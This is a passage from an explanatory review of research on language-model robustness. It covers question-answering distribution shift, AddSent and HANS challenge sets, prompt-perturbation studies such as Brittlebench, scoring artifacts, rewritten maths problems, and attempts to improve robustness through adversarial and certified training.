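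High SQuAD scores were therefore real evidence of skill at SQuAD-style questions about Wikipedia, though that skill could still include shortcuts.

It is less clear why the models did so much worse on Reddit and Amazon. The researchers checked whether the new questions called for different kinds of answer, such as more names or fewer numbers. On Reddit, these differences predicted only two or three points of the 14-point fall, and differences in sentence structure predicted 1.9. In a hand-checked sample, 20.3% of Reddit questions required knowledge of the world to match their wording to the passage's, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD, but differences in the reasoning required explained almost none of the fall. Removing faulty questions from a large sample of the Amazon set didn't help explain the fall there either.

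A single model's results can also mislead. One XLNet model's exact-match score fell by about 40 points on the *New York Times* questions and its F1 by nearly 10, far more than for other XLNet models with similar SQuAD scores. The researchers suspected unusual punctuation characters, but converting them to plain ones didn't fix the problem.

### Which models beat the line?

Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. The best of them, Delphi (unrelated to the moral-judgement model of the same name), did better on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained only on SQuAD, and its scores were well above the line. Many of the others gained little or nothing from the extra data.

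*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to more than 350 models, with SQuAD as the standard test and 15 other datasets as the new data. Among models fine-tuned in the usual way and with similar SQuAD scores, design and number of parameters made little difference to performance on the new data. Two training methods intended to improve robustness made no noticeable difference either.

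The main exceptions were models with little or no training on SQuAD, which were well above the line. Some were given only the passage and question, and others were also given a few worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When the researchers instead fine-tuned GPT models on a small number of SQuAD examples, effective robustness fell as they raised the number from 16 to 1,024. Fine-tuning apparently improves a model's performance on SQuAD faster than its performance on other question-answering tests.

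These models didn't necessarily give better answers. On SQuAD, the best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher than the best model with examples in its prompt, and the two had similar scores on the other datasets.

The comparison also has a problem, because SQuAD is familiar data for a model fine-tuned on it but not for a model that has never trained on it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows a separate fitted line for each of two groups of image classifiers trained on different collections of pictures. Part of the prompted models' apparent robustness may reflect lower SQuAD scores because those models were not trained on the dataset's style of answer.

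### AddSent from 2017 to 2023

AddSent, which adds a misleading sentence to a SQuAD passage, is one of the few old tests with results from several generations of models. The most recent score below comes from *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023).

| Model | Year of model or study | SQuAD | AddSent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
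| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81.1 | 39.4 | Jia and Liang |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | 2017 | 78.5 | 46.6 | Jia and Liang |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | Bowman |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | Bowman |
| XLNet (leaderboard version) | 2019 | 95.1 | 76.5 | Miller and colleagues |
| Best fine-tuned model | 2023 | 93.8 | 84.1 | Gupta and colleagues |

Bowman concludes that progress through 2019 had halved the error rate, counting from ReasoNet, the 2017 study's best model on SQuAD. But Mnemonic Reader, which did worse on SQuAD, had the study's highest AddSent score, 46.6. Counting from that score, the error rate had fallen by about two fifths by the time of XLNet-Base, which is still a large improvement in two years.

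Some of the improvement on AddSent came with better reading in general. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) attributes its BERT model's good AddSent score largely to high accuracy on normal passages. Miller and colleagues ran AddSent on 93 leaderboard models and found that each extra point on SQuAD came with about 1.5 more points on AddSent. In their tests, XLNet led the ReasoNet ensemble by 12.5 points on SQuAD. At that rate, its lead on AddSent would have been 19 points, but it was 40.

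The line fits AddSent less well than it fits the Reddit or Amazon questions, so it is only a rough guide to AddSent scores. For example, two versions of BERT-Large scored 92.7 and 93.3 on SQuAD but 61.3 and 71.2 on AddSent. SQuAD scores predict how well a model will handle unfamiliar text better than they predict how well it will handle a deliberately misleading sentence.

The final score in the table, 84.1, is probably on a different scale from the others. Jia and Liang counted only the worst result for each question. Gupta and colleagues used 2,560 altered passages and apparently counted each one separately, which is more lenient. But they left out the 213 questions in every 1,000 that have no altered passage, which are easier and raise the older scores.

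AddOneSent gives a better comparison because it has only one altered passage per question. The leaderboard XLNet scored 83.5 on all 1,000 questions. If it got its usual 95.1 on the 213 unaltered ones, its score on the rest was about

$$\frac{83.5 - 0.213 \times 95.1}{0.787} \approx 80$$

The same calculation gives about 41 for the ReasoNet ensemble, and the best model in the 2023 study scored 85.0. Most of the improvement had therefore happened by 2019, after developers began pretraining models on large amounts of ordinary text. The gap hadn't quite closed, since the 2023 study's best model still lost 8.8 points on the altered passages, about twice as much as people lost in 2017.

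### Nineteen models on 101 tests

Gupta and colleagues wanted to know which robustness problems were still worth studying. They read 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairings of a training set with a test set that came from another source or was built to be difficult. They then fine-tuned 19 models from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5 families on the training sets. The models ranged from 60 million to about 13 billion parameters.

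They considered a pairing no longer useful for research on unfamiliar data if at least one model scored over 90% on the standard test and lost no more than 3 points on the unfamiliar one. Fourteen pairings qualified, and a small model was often enough. Several involved sentiment, such as one in which T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 96.0% on the film reviews it had trained on and 97.5% on business reviews from Yelp. Inference models trained on MultiNLI also did well on SNLI, but not on sentences from dialogue.

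Most tests of paraphrase detection and of checking claims against evidence remained difficult. Reading comprehension did too, and no model both scored over 90 on the standard test and did about as well on text from another source. A raw gap can exaggerate the problem, though. The best model trained on SQuAD scored 24.9 points lower on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, than on SQuAD, but Miller and colleagues note that people's scores on the two datasets also differ by 10 points.

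The results on challenge sets were similarly mixed. The table shows the best score by any fine-tuned model that reached at least 85% on its standard test:

| Test | Best score | Loss from standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews edited to reverse the sentiment | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | none |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| SNLI, hard part | 85.5 | 6.6 |
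| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| Paraphrases with scrambled words (PAWS-QQP) | 50.9 | 42.2 |

On HANS, a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%. A model that scored 70.3% on the subsequence items got about 41% of the misleading pairs right, if it got all the entailed pairs right. BERT got 4% of the misleading pairs right in 2019. The study also lists a best score of 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which can't be correct if no model got much above 70% on two of its three equal parts. The Adversarial NLI score, like others on adversarially collected tests, doesn't measure ability.

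Better training data seemed to help with inference. The researchers trained the largest T5 on WANLI, a newer dataset that people and a language model wrote together. The model's standard score was only 78.3%, but it didn't do markedly worse on any part of HANS or on the hard part of SNLI.

### Basic abilities and contrast sets

CheckList's simple tests of single abilities were still hard for models that did well on standard tests. Gupta and colleagues gave 53 CheckList tests for detecting duplicate questions to 19 models that had all scored above 89% on the standard test for that task. Each model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the CheckList tests and below 60% on 15% to 35% of them. On seven tests, no model scored above 60%.

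Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off, and on some tests accuracy fell by 10 points from one size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA 2 and Tülu 2, did no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

For contrast sets, the researchers used Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and put eight worked examples in the prompt. They emphasise that its consistency (the share of groups in which it got every item right) was well below its accuracy on the original items. Again, some of that difference is expected, because a model is less likely to get a whole group right than a single item, so the 2020 consistency results are a fairer comparison. Consistency had risen a lot since then on four datasets, including film reviews, but on two others it had not kept up with the rise in standard scores. Asking the model to reason step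 by step didn't improve consistency on any dataset.

### How often did attacks really succeed?

Gupta and colleagues also reexamined automatic attacks such as TextFooler. Papers usually report the share of correctly labelled items for which an attack found a change that altered the model's answer. This counts a change as a success even if it alters the right answer too. Their stricter version is

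$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{changed items that meet all three conditions}}{\text{items the model first got right}}$$

The model must now give a wrong label, the original label must still be correct, and a separate program must fail to detect the tampering. The researchers trained that program on TextFooler's output and had GPT-4 decide whether the original label was still correct.

On MultiNLI, TextFooler's success rate against the largest GPT-2 fell from 94.9% to 6%. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, fell by 51.5 percentage points in the researchers' main comparison. For three of the five attacks, about 40% of the changes to MultiNLI items altered the correct label. GPT-4's judgements agreed with a human's only about 80% of the time on TextFooler's MultiNLI examples, and each test used only 100 items, but the finding still supports the earlier human studies.

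The 6% figure makes the model look more robust than it was. If TextFooler changed the correct label in about 40% of cases, removing those would leave a success rate of perhaps 55%. Most of the remaining fall comes from the detector, which was trained on the same attack it was meant to catch. Counting the detector is reasonable when measuring the security of a whole system, which might well include one. But a model that mislabels a fair rewording has still made a mistake, even if a detector flags the text as altered.

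### What pretraining and size changed

Pretraining brought the clearest gains. It had closed most of the gap on AddSent by 2019, and by 2023 fine-tuned models did well on film and product reviews from new sources and on the simplest HANS rule. It is harder to tell how much model size helped on its own. Larger models usually scored higher on both standard and altered tests, but Awadalla and colleagues found no extra robustness from size alone, and the gains on CheckList levelled off.

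Large gaps remained in reading text from unfamiliar sources, the other two HANS rules, paraphrases that depend on word order, and some very basic abilities. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to about 13 billion parameters and left out proprietary models and much larger ones. Their results are good evidence about the specialised models that many organisations could afford to train in 2023, but not about the strongest models of that year.

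## How robust are the language models of 2025 and 2026?

Researchers trained or fine-tuned most of the models described so far to do a single task, using data they could inspect. People now use one general model for many tasks by giving it written instructions, called a prompt.

Developers rarely disclose what these models trained on, so outside testers often can't tell which questions are out-of-distribution. They also can't be sure that the developer kept a benchmark out of the training data. Kodavali and Singh (2026) warn in *LANTERN* that leaked test questions can raise scores.

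Testers compare a model's performance on original and altered prompts. Some make changes that don't affect the right answer, such as adding typos. Others rewrite a benchmark's questions so that the right answer changes and a memorised one no longer helps. Much of this work uses small open-weight models because they are cheap to run, but their failures are weak evidence about the strongest models.

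### Fifteen ways to change a prompt

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The changes come in four groups:

- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing words like "the"
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text
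- added context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

They tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose sizes are not public, and six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The first version of the study, from March 2026, put the largest drop at about 12%. In an October revision, the largest average loss from a single change is 27.3 points, for Qwen3 8B when the researchers added quotation marks to prompts with worked examples. The table gives the revised results for prompts without worked examples. It shows each model's average score on the original questions, then the percentage points it lost under the most harmful change in each group:

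| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
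| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

GPT-5 scores below a 32-billion-parameter model here because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and asked only for the letter of the answer. The table is therefore a poor guide to which model is best. The averages are also uncertain because they rest on only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's 9.3-point loss runs from 4.1 to 17.2 points.

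Every model lost at least 6 points to some word-level change, but these changes were severe. In the typo test, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo. The test that hurt Claude most inserted up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. Few people type like that. Averaged over all 15 changes, Claude lost 1.5 points and GPT-5 about 4. Paraphrases, which are closer to how real prompts differ, cost every model except GPT-5 little or nothing. (GPT-4o's rewording may also have made some questions clearer.)

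The altered questions were much fairer than those produced by the older synonym attacks. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes, and it found only five in which the change had removed something needed for the answer. In a smaller sample, its verdicts matched those of human experts 94% of the time. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) used a language model to check whether a separate set of perturbations preserved the original meaning. It accepted all the padding and formatting changes but only 74% of the word-level ones. A garbled question can evidently lose some of its meaning and still have the same right answer.

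Letting a model reason before it answers didn't help much. Under three of the harshest word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.79 points when it answered directly and 2.38 when it reasoned step by step. These figures are averages over all questions, while the table averages over benchmarks, so the two aren't comparable.

### How much do the rankings change?

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. One swap anywhere in the ranking counts as a change, so the figure is not the rate of reversals between two given models, as Tran describes it. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are less than two points apart on the original questions, so a small change in their scores can swap them.

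A better guide to the size of the changes is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For *n* models it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where *d* is the number of places a model moves. If two neighbours among six models swap, each moves one place, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, which is not much worse than one such swap. Added line breaks gave 0.63, a serious reshuffle. If someone is choosing between two open models with similar scores, a few line breaks in the test prompt could decide the matter.

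### Half of the variance isn't half of the mistakes

The study's other prominent finding is that perturbations account for about half of the variance in the results of most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. To calculate this, Romanou and colleagues give each answer a value *Y* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then split the variance of *Y* into a part due to the question, *D*, and a part due to the perturbation, *P*:

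$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]) + \mathbb{E}_D[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]$$

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the results vary between versions of the same question.

Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded four ways. It gets one question right every time and the other right twice. Its average scores are 1 and 0.5, and the variance of these averages is 0.0625. The variance across wordings is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, which averages to 0.125. The total variance is 0.1875, and two thirds of it comes from the wording.

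This share measures how unstable the answers are, but not how much accuracy a model loses. In the example, the model might have got the original version of the second question wrong, in which case its average score would rise on the altered versions. A model that is only guessing may also pick a different option each time the wording changes, which adds to the variance even though the new wording didn't make the model less able to answer. This may partly explain why wording accounts for more than half of the variance on a test as hard as GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to many models having reached similar levels on that benchmark. They also ran each version only once, so any random variation between runs counts as an effect of the wording.

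An average score can also hide instability. When Tran swapped easily confused words in a set of science questions, about fifty answers changed, but each model's overall accuracy hardly moved because the swaps made some right answers wrong and corrected some wrong ones by chance.

### When the scoring causes the failure

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues ask how much of language models' sensitivity to prompt wording is a flaw in the models and how much is an artifact of the evaluation. An artifact can arise when a scoring program gives credit only for an exact match. If the right answer is "72", for example, the reply "She sold 72 clips" scores zero. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are right, but a reworded prompt leads it to write 20 of those 90 as full sentences. Its score falls from 90% to 70% even though just as many answers are right, and a program that accepted full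 sentences would report no drop.

A study of single added words provides good evidence that the answer format matters. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, took 900 questions on science, school mathematics and general subjects and added one word to the end of each. The word might be polite ("please"), unrelated ("banana") or an insult. In the main experiment, each model had to answer with a single token. The researchers then repeated the test and let the models answer freely. The table gives accuracy, in percent, with no added word and with an unrelated one:

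| Model | One token, original | One token, word added | Free answer, original | Free answer, word added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 45.9 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 60.3 | 76.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 25.1 | 39.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 30.4 | 38.2 | 34.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 15.7 | 13.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | 19.5 | 30.8 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 17.8 |

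Gemini's loss shrank from 13 points to less than 2. With free answers, only four of the 35 comparisons between original and altered questions were statistically significant, two for Gemini and two for Qwen2.5 7B.

The one-token rule makes the scoring strict, but it also stops a model from working through a mathematics problem. The model must answer immediately after the added word. When Gemini had to answer in one token, a strong insult at the end of the question reduced its accuracy by 20.5% of the original figure, while the same kind of insult in the middle reduced it by only 1.8%.

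These results give little support to popular advice about being polite or rude to chatbots. Polite words didn't significantly improve any model's overall accuracy. In the one-token test, unrelated words usually did more damage than mild insults. Much of the effect therefore came from adding a stray word rather than from its tone. The study's open-weight models have at most 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash are cheaper, faster members of their families.

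Some of the largest drops in Brittlebench probably have a similar cause. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% when the researchers added quotation marks, and 10.7% when the prompt also included worked examples. Most of the benchmarks offer four options, so a model that guessed would get roughly 25%. The score of 10.7% suggests that many replies contained no answer that the scoring program could recognise. Romanou and colleagues describe a set-up in which a model must put its chosen letter between two markers, and a program reads only the text between them. A model that picked the right option but put the letter elsewhere would get no credit.

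Changing how a model is evaluated can affect its score more than changing the questions. Qwen3 32B averaged 54.8% on the original questions in the March version of the study and 81.5% in the revised results. That difference is larger than the loss from any perturbation in the table.

The study's tests of programming and mathematics are also hard to interpret. Splitting words and adding typos in programming tasks cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied these errors into its code. For example, it wrote "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the code wouldn't run. This is a real failure, but Romanou and colleagues point out that the intended logic was often still there. On school mathematics, adding context such as a persona or an emotional appeal raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%. The added context contains no mathematics, so the original score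 must have understated what the model could do.

A right answer in the wrong format is still a failure when another program has to read the output, such as when a company needs a single letter to store in a database. But a test of knowledge or reasoning should give credit for a right answer in an unexpected form. Testers can check whether it does by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong.

### New numbers in old problems

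Testers can rewrite a benchmark's questions to check whether a model has memorised them. GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning some of these problems into templates, so that a tester can change the numbers and calculate the new answer. According to Kodavali and Singh's summary, models' scores fell when the numbers changed. The GSM-Symbolic paper became a standard citation for the argument that high GSM8K scores may not reflect stable mathematical reasoning.

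The lower scores have other possible explanations. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a person who can easily work out 6 × 12 may slip on 647 × 128 while using the same method. Later work on changed numbers found that calculation mistakes caused many of the failures, especially with larger numbers, though some models also made reasoning errors. A careless rewrite can also produce a problem that makes no sense or has the wrong official answer.

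Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tried to rule out these explanations by keeping the numbers small and the steps the same. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The method works like this:

1. A language model writes the solution as a formula, here 48 + 48/2. The program checks that it gives the official answer, 72.
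2. The model proposes new values that suit the story, such as 30 friends and "a fifth as many".
3. The program puts these into the formula and gets 30 + 30/5, or 36.
4. The model lists the exact words to change in the problem, and the program changes only those.
5. Automatic checks discard rewrites that look inconsistent, such as one that updates a number in one place but not in another.

They began with problems that the larger GPT-OSS model had answered correctly. They then gave the rewritten versions to three models. The table shows accuracy in percent, with MAWPS and MultiArith as two older sets of simpler problems:

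| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3 | 87.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0 | 80.6 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4 | 74.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 |

Barker and colleagues report GSM8K drops of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points, measuring each model's fall from 100%. That baseline makes sense for GPT-OSS, which had solved all the selected problems, but the other two models hadn't. Gemma 4 had scored only 81.4% on the original GSM8K questions, so much of its 25.8-point drop may come from problems it couldn't solve in their original form. Subtracting its new score from its old one gives a drop of 7 points, but that is probably too low, since the problems GPT-OSS can solve are likely to be easier than average. The true drop should be between 7 and 25.8 points.

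The 12.2-point drop for GPT-OSS may be too high. It is measured from 100%, which assumes that the model would get every original problem right a second time. Some of the rewritten problems may also be faulty. The longer stories in GSM8K are hard to rewrite, and only 39% of its problems made it through the rewriting and the checks, compared with 94% and 96% for the simpler sets. The checks were mostly automatic, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that subtle inconsistencies could remain. They also note that a long answer cut off before the end may count as an arithmetic mistake.

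The results for the simpler sets are evidence that these models don't just remember answers. Both sets have been public for about a decade, so the models could easily have seen them in training, yet changing the numbers in the problems made almost no difference. GPT-OSS got all 570 of the rewritten MultiArith problems right. The models are probably somewhat fragile on longer problems, but how fragile is uncertain, and none of these three models was among the strongest of 2026.

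### An exam of easy questions

The strongest models can now help with mathematics far beyond GSM8K, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 models from leading companies make such mistakes. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

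The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that test the same skill but change details such as the names or layout. The models had no search, code or other tools. Another language model marked the answers against a reference. A later check of the answers marked wrong found that only 3% might have been acceptable, so strict scoring can't plausibly explain most of these failures.

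Kelly and colleagues counted an original question as easy, and kept it, only if at least three of the four people who tried it with pen and paper got it right. On the questions they kept, people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. The five best models were more accurate, at 96% to 98% on a single try, but the exam's main purpose was to measure consistency.

The researchers collected six answers to each question from every model. If *c* of the six are right, the chance that four answers drawn at random from them are all right is

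$$\text{pass}^4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A family's score is the product of the scores for its four questions, which gives the chance of getting 16 right answers out of 16. This is a very strict standard. Suppose a model answers each question six times and makes one mistake in the 24 answers. Its accuracy is 96%, but it scores 5/15 on the question with the mistake, so its score for the family is 33%.

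The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each got at least one right answer in every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. Some of the faster, cheaper models were far less consistent, and the lowest score among the 12 models the paper highlights was 18.6%.

### How 97% becomes 86%

A simple calculation shows why small error rates matter when a model has to be right every time. If it is right 97% of the time and each try is independent of the others, the chance of five right answers in a row is

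$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

This only illustrates the effect and isn't how Kelly and colleagues got their 86%. Their measure requires 16 right answers, and with independent tries the result would be much lower:

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

The best models did far better than 61% because their mistakes were not independent. These models tended to fail repeatedly on the same families and to answer the others correctly every time. This mostly helps users, because a task that has worked many times will probably work again. But asking again is less likely to fix a wrong answer than if mistakes were independent.

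We can't say whether people would be more consistent than the models, because the people in the study answered only the original questions, once each, and nobody had to get 16 answers right. All four people succeeded on 86 of the 136 original questions (63%), but that figure compares different people.

The exam also has a milder form of the selection problem that Bowman identified. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they screened the variants in a similar way, so the error rate should be lower on easy questions in general than on the exam. The problem is milder because a single wrong answer was enough to keep a question, and because 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

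Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Pictures appear in only 58% of the questions, so mistakes were more common there than in the rest of the exam. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, probably because a model that has misread a picture goes on to reason from the wrong facts. A model that could use tools to enlarge part of the picture might do better, but the exam didn't test this.

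## What did developers do about the failures, and did it work?

The obvious repair for a failure is to train the model on examples of it. Jia and Liang tried this in 2017, in the paper that introduced AddSent. Having workers write a misleading sentence for every passage in SQuAD's training set would have cost too much, so they used the rough sentences that their program produced before workers corrected them. They trained BiDAF from scratch on the altered and original passages together, and trained a second copy on the original passages alone. These are the two models' F1 scores:

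| Test passages | Trained on original passages | Trained on original and altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent with new fake answers, sentence placed first | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retraining seemed to have nearly solved the problem, though the model scored 0.7 points lower on unaltered passages. Jia and Liang then moved the misleading sentence from the end of the passage to the start and used new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for questions about people. On these passages, the retrained model did little better than the original.

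They concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. The training data made both habits easy to learn, because the misleading sentence always came last and its fake answer came from a list of 26. Recognising the fake answers may have mattered more, because a model that always ignored the last sentence would miss ordinary questions whose answers are there, and the score on unaltered passages barely fell. The new test changed both the fake answers and the position of the misleading sentence, so it can't show which habit mattered more.

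### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail a challenge set because its training data lacked something or because its design can't handle the task. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell which. They took a model trained on ordinary data, fine-tuned it on a few challenge examples (1,000 at most), and tested it again on both the ordinary test set and other challenge examples. There are three possible outcomes:

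- **The gap closes and the ordinary score holds.** This points to a gap in the training data. One inference test added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, because models tended to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. After 100 examples, ESIM had recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost.
- **Neither score changes much.** This points to a weakness in the model. It happened with misspelled hypotheses such as "I have disobeyed your ordets." A version of ESIM that also read individual letters did no better.
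- **The ordinary score falls.** The challenge examples then conflict with the ordinary data in some way. On a test of numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples but became substantially worse at MultiNLI.

A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, so Liu and colleagues looked for a shortcut in the numerical test. They found that three rules label 82% of its 7,596 items correctly:

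1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

None of the rules uses the numbers in an item. One item says that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, and its hypothesis is that he has less than 750. The hypothesis follows, but the second rule labels it "neutral". That rule is still right for 95% of the items it applies to, so a model could score well by learning something like it.

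Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 AddSent examples closed more than 60% of the gap between its SQuAD and AddSent scores, but reduced its SQuAD score by about 7%. Jia and Liang's retraining had lowered the SQuAD score much less, probably because they kept the ordinary passages in the training data. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off for a RoBERTa model that judges statements about tables. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its performance on altered examples but worsened it on the original test sets.

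The method is more useful for diagnosis than for repair, and even the diagnosis can be wrong. Every item in the negation test ends with the same phrase, so a model could close the gap by learning to ignore that phrase and still fail on other negations. A model that doesn't adapt after 1,000 examples might adapt after many more. McCoy and colleagues used 30,000 examples to bring BERT close to 100% on HANS.

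### Does training on people's trick questions help?

People can invent more varied examples than AddSent's rules can, so training on examples people wrote to fool a model might teach a model something more general. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, a randomised experiment that cost about $50,000. They randomly assigned 741 workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Workers trying to fool a model earned an extra 15 cents each time they succeeded.

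The researchers then built training sets of about 11,300 questions each, matched so that every passage had the same number of questions in each set. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answer exactly matched the correct one after training on each set, in percent. Earlier researchers had collected the first two test sets adversarially, while the other three are ordinary ones:

| Training questions | Questions written to fool RoBERTa | DROP | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
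|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 37.0 |
| Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | 21.3 | 38.1 | 65.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Written with no model | 12.8 | 24.4 | 66.4 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

Training on the adversarial questions improved scores on the adversarial tests but lowered them on the ordinary ones. The harm was clearer with BERT, which scored significantly higher on nine of 12 datasets from other sources when trained on the ordinary questions instead of the adversarial ones. On six of those nine, the difference was more than 10 points.

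One likely reason is that the workers learned to avoid certain kinds of questions. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers earned few bonuses by asking about them, and a model trained on the questions that fooled BERT got little practice with dates. The random sample from the same workers had 103 questions beginning with "when", which may partly explain why it was usually better training data.

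Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round of data collection was too few. They ran 20 rounds on an inference task with only ten passages. Three separate groups of workers wrote hypotheses. One worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and one tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and other workers checked the labels.

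For the final test, the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same passages without using a model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's hypotheses scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones, but they were more varied and had fewer clues to the answer in the hypothesis alone.

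These two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and after one round ordinary data also did better in the later study. Wallace and colleagues also trained on hypotheses that had failed to fool the model, so their training data resembled the random sample that worked better in the question-answering experiment.

The most important difference is that Wallace and colleagues mainly tested their models on new hypotheses about familiar passages, while Kaushik and colleagues used datasets from other sources. When Wallace and colleagues tried HANS and MultiNLI's mismatched test set, all three kinds of training data gave similar results, with no noticeable improvement over the starting model. Many rounds of adversarial collection can therefore teach a model to handle a wider range of statements about familiar material. Neither study gives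 much reason to expect better performance on ordinary text from a new source.

### A guarantee against synonyms

Training examples can't cover every possible rewording. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used film reviews in which each word could change to a similar one, giving the median review 10³¹ possible versions. They adapted interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition, to prove that a model labels all the versions correctly without testing it on each one.

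They first listed the allowed substitutes for each word, which were up to eight words with similar meanings, and used a language model to reject those that didn't fit the sentence. The proof then works like this:

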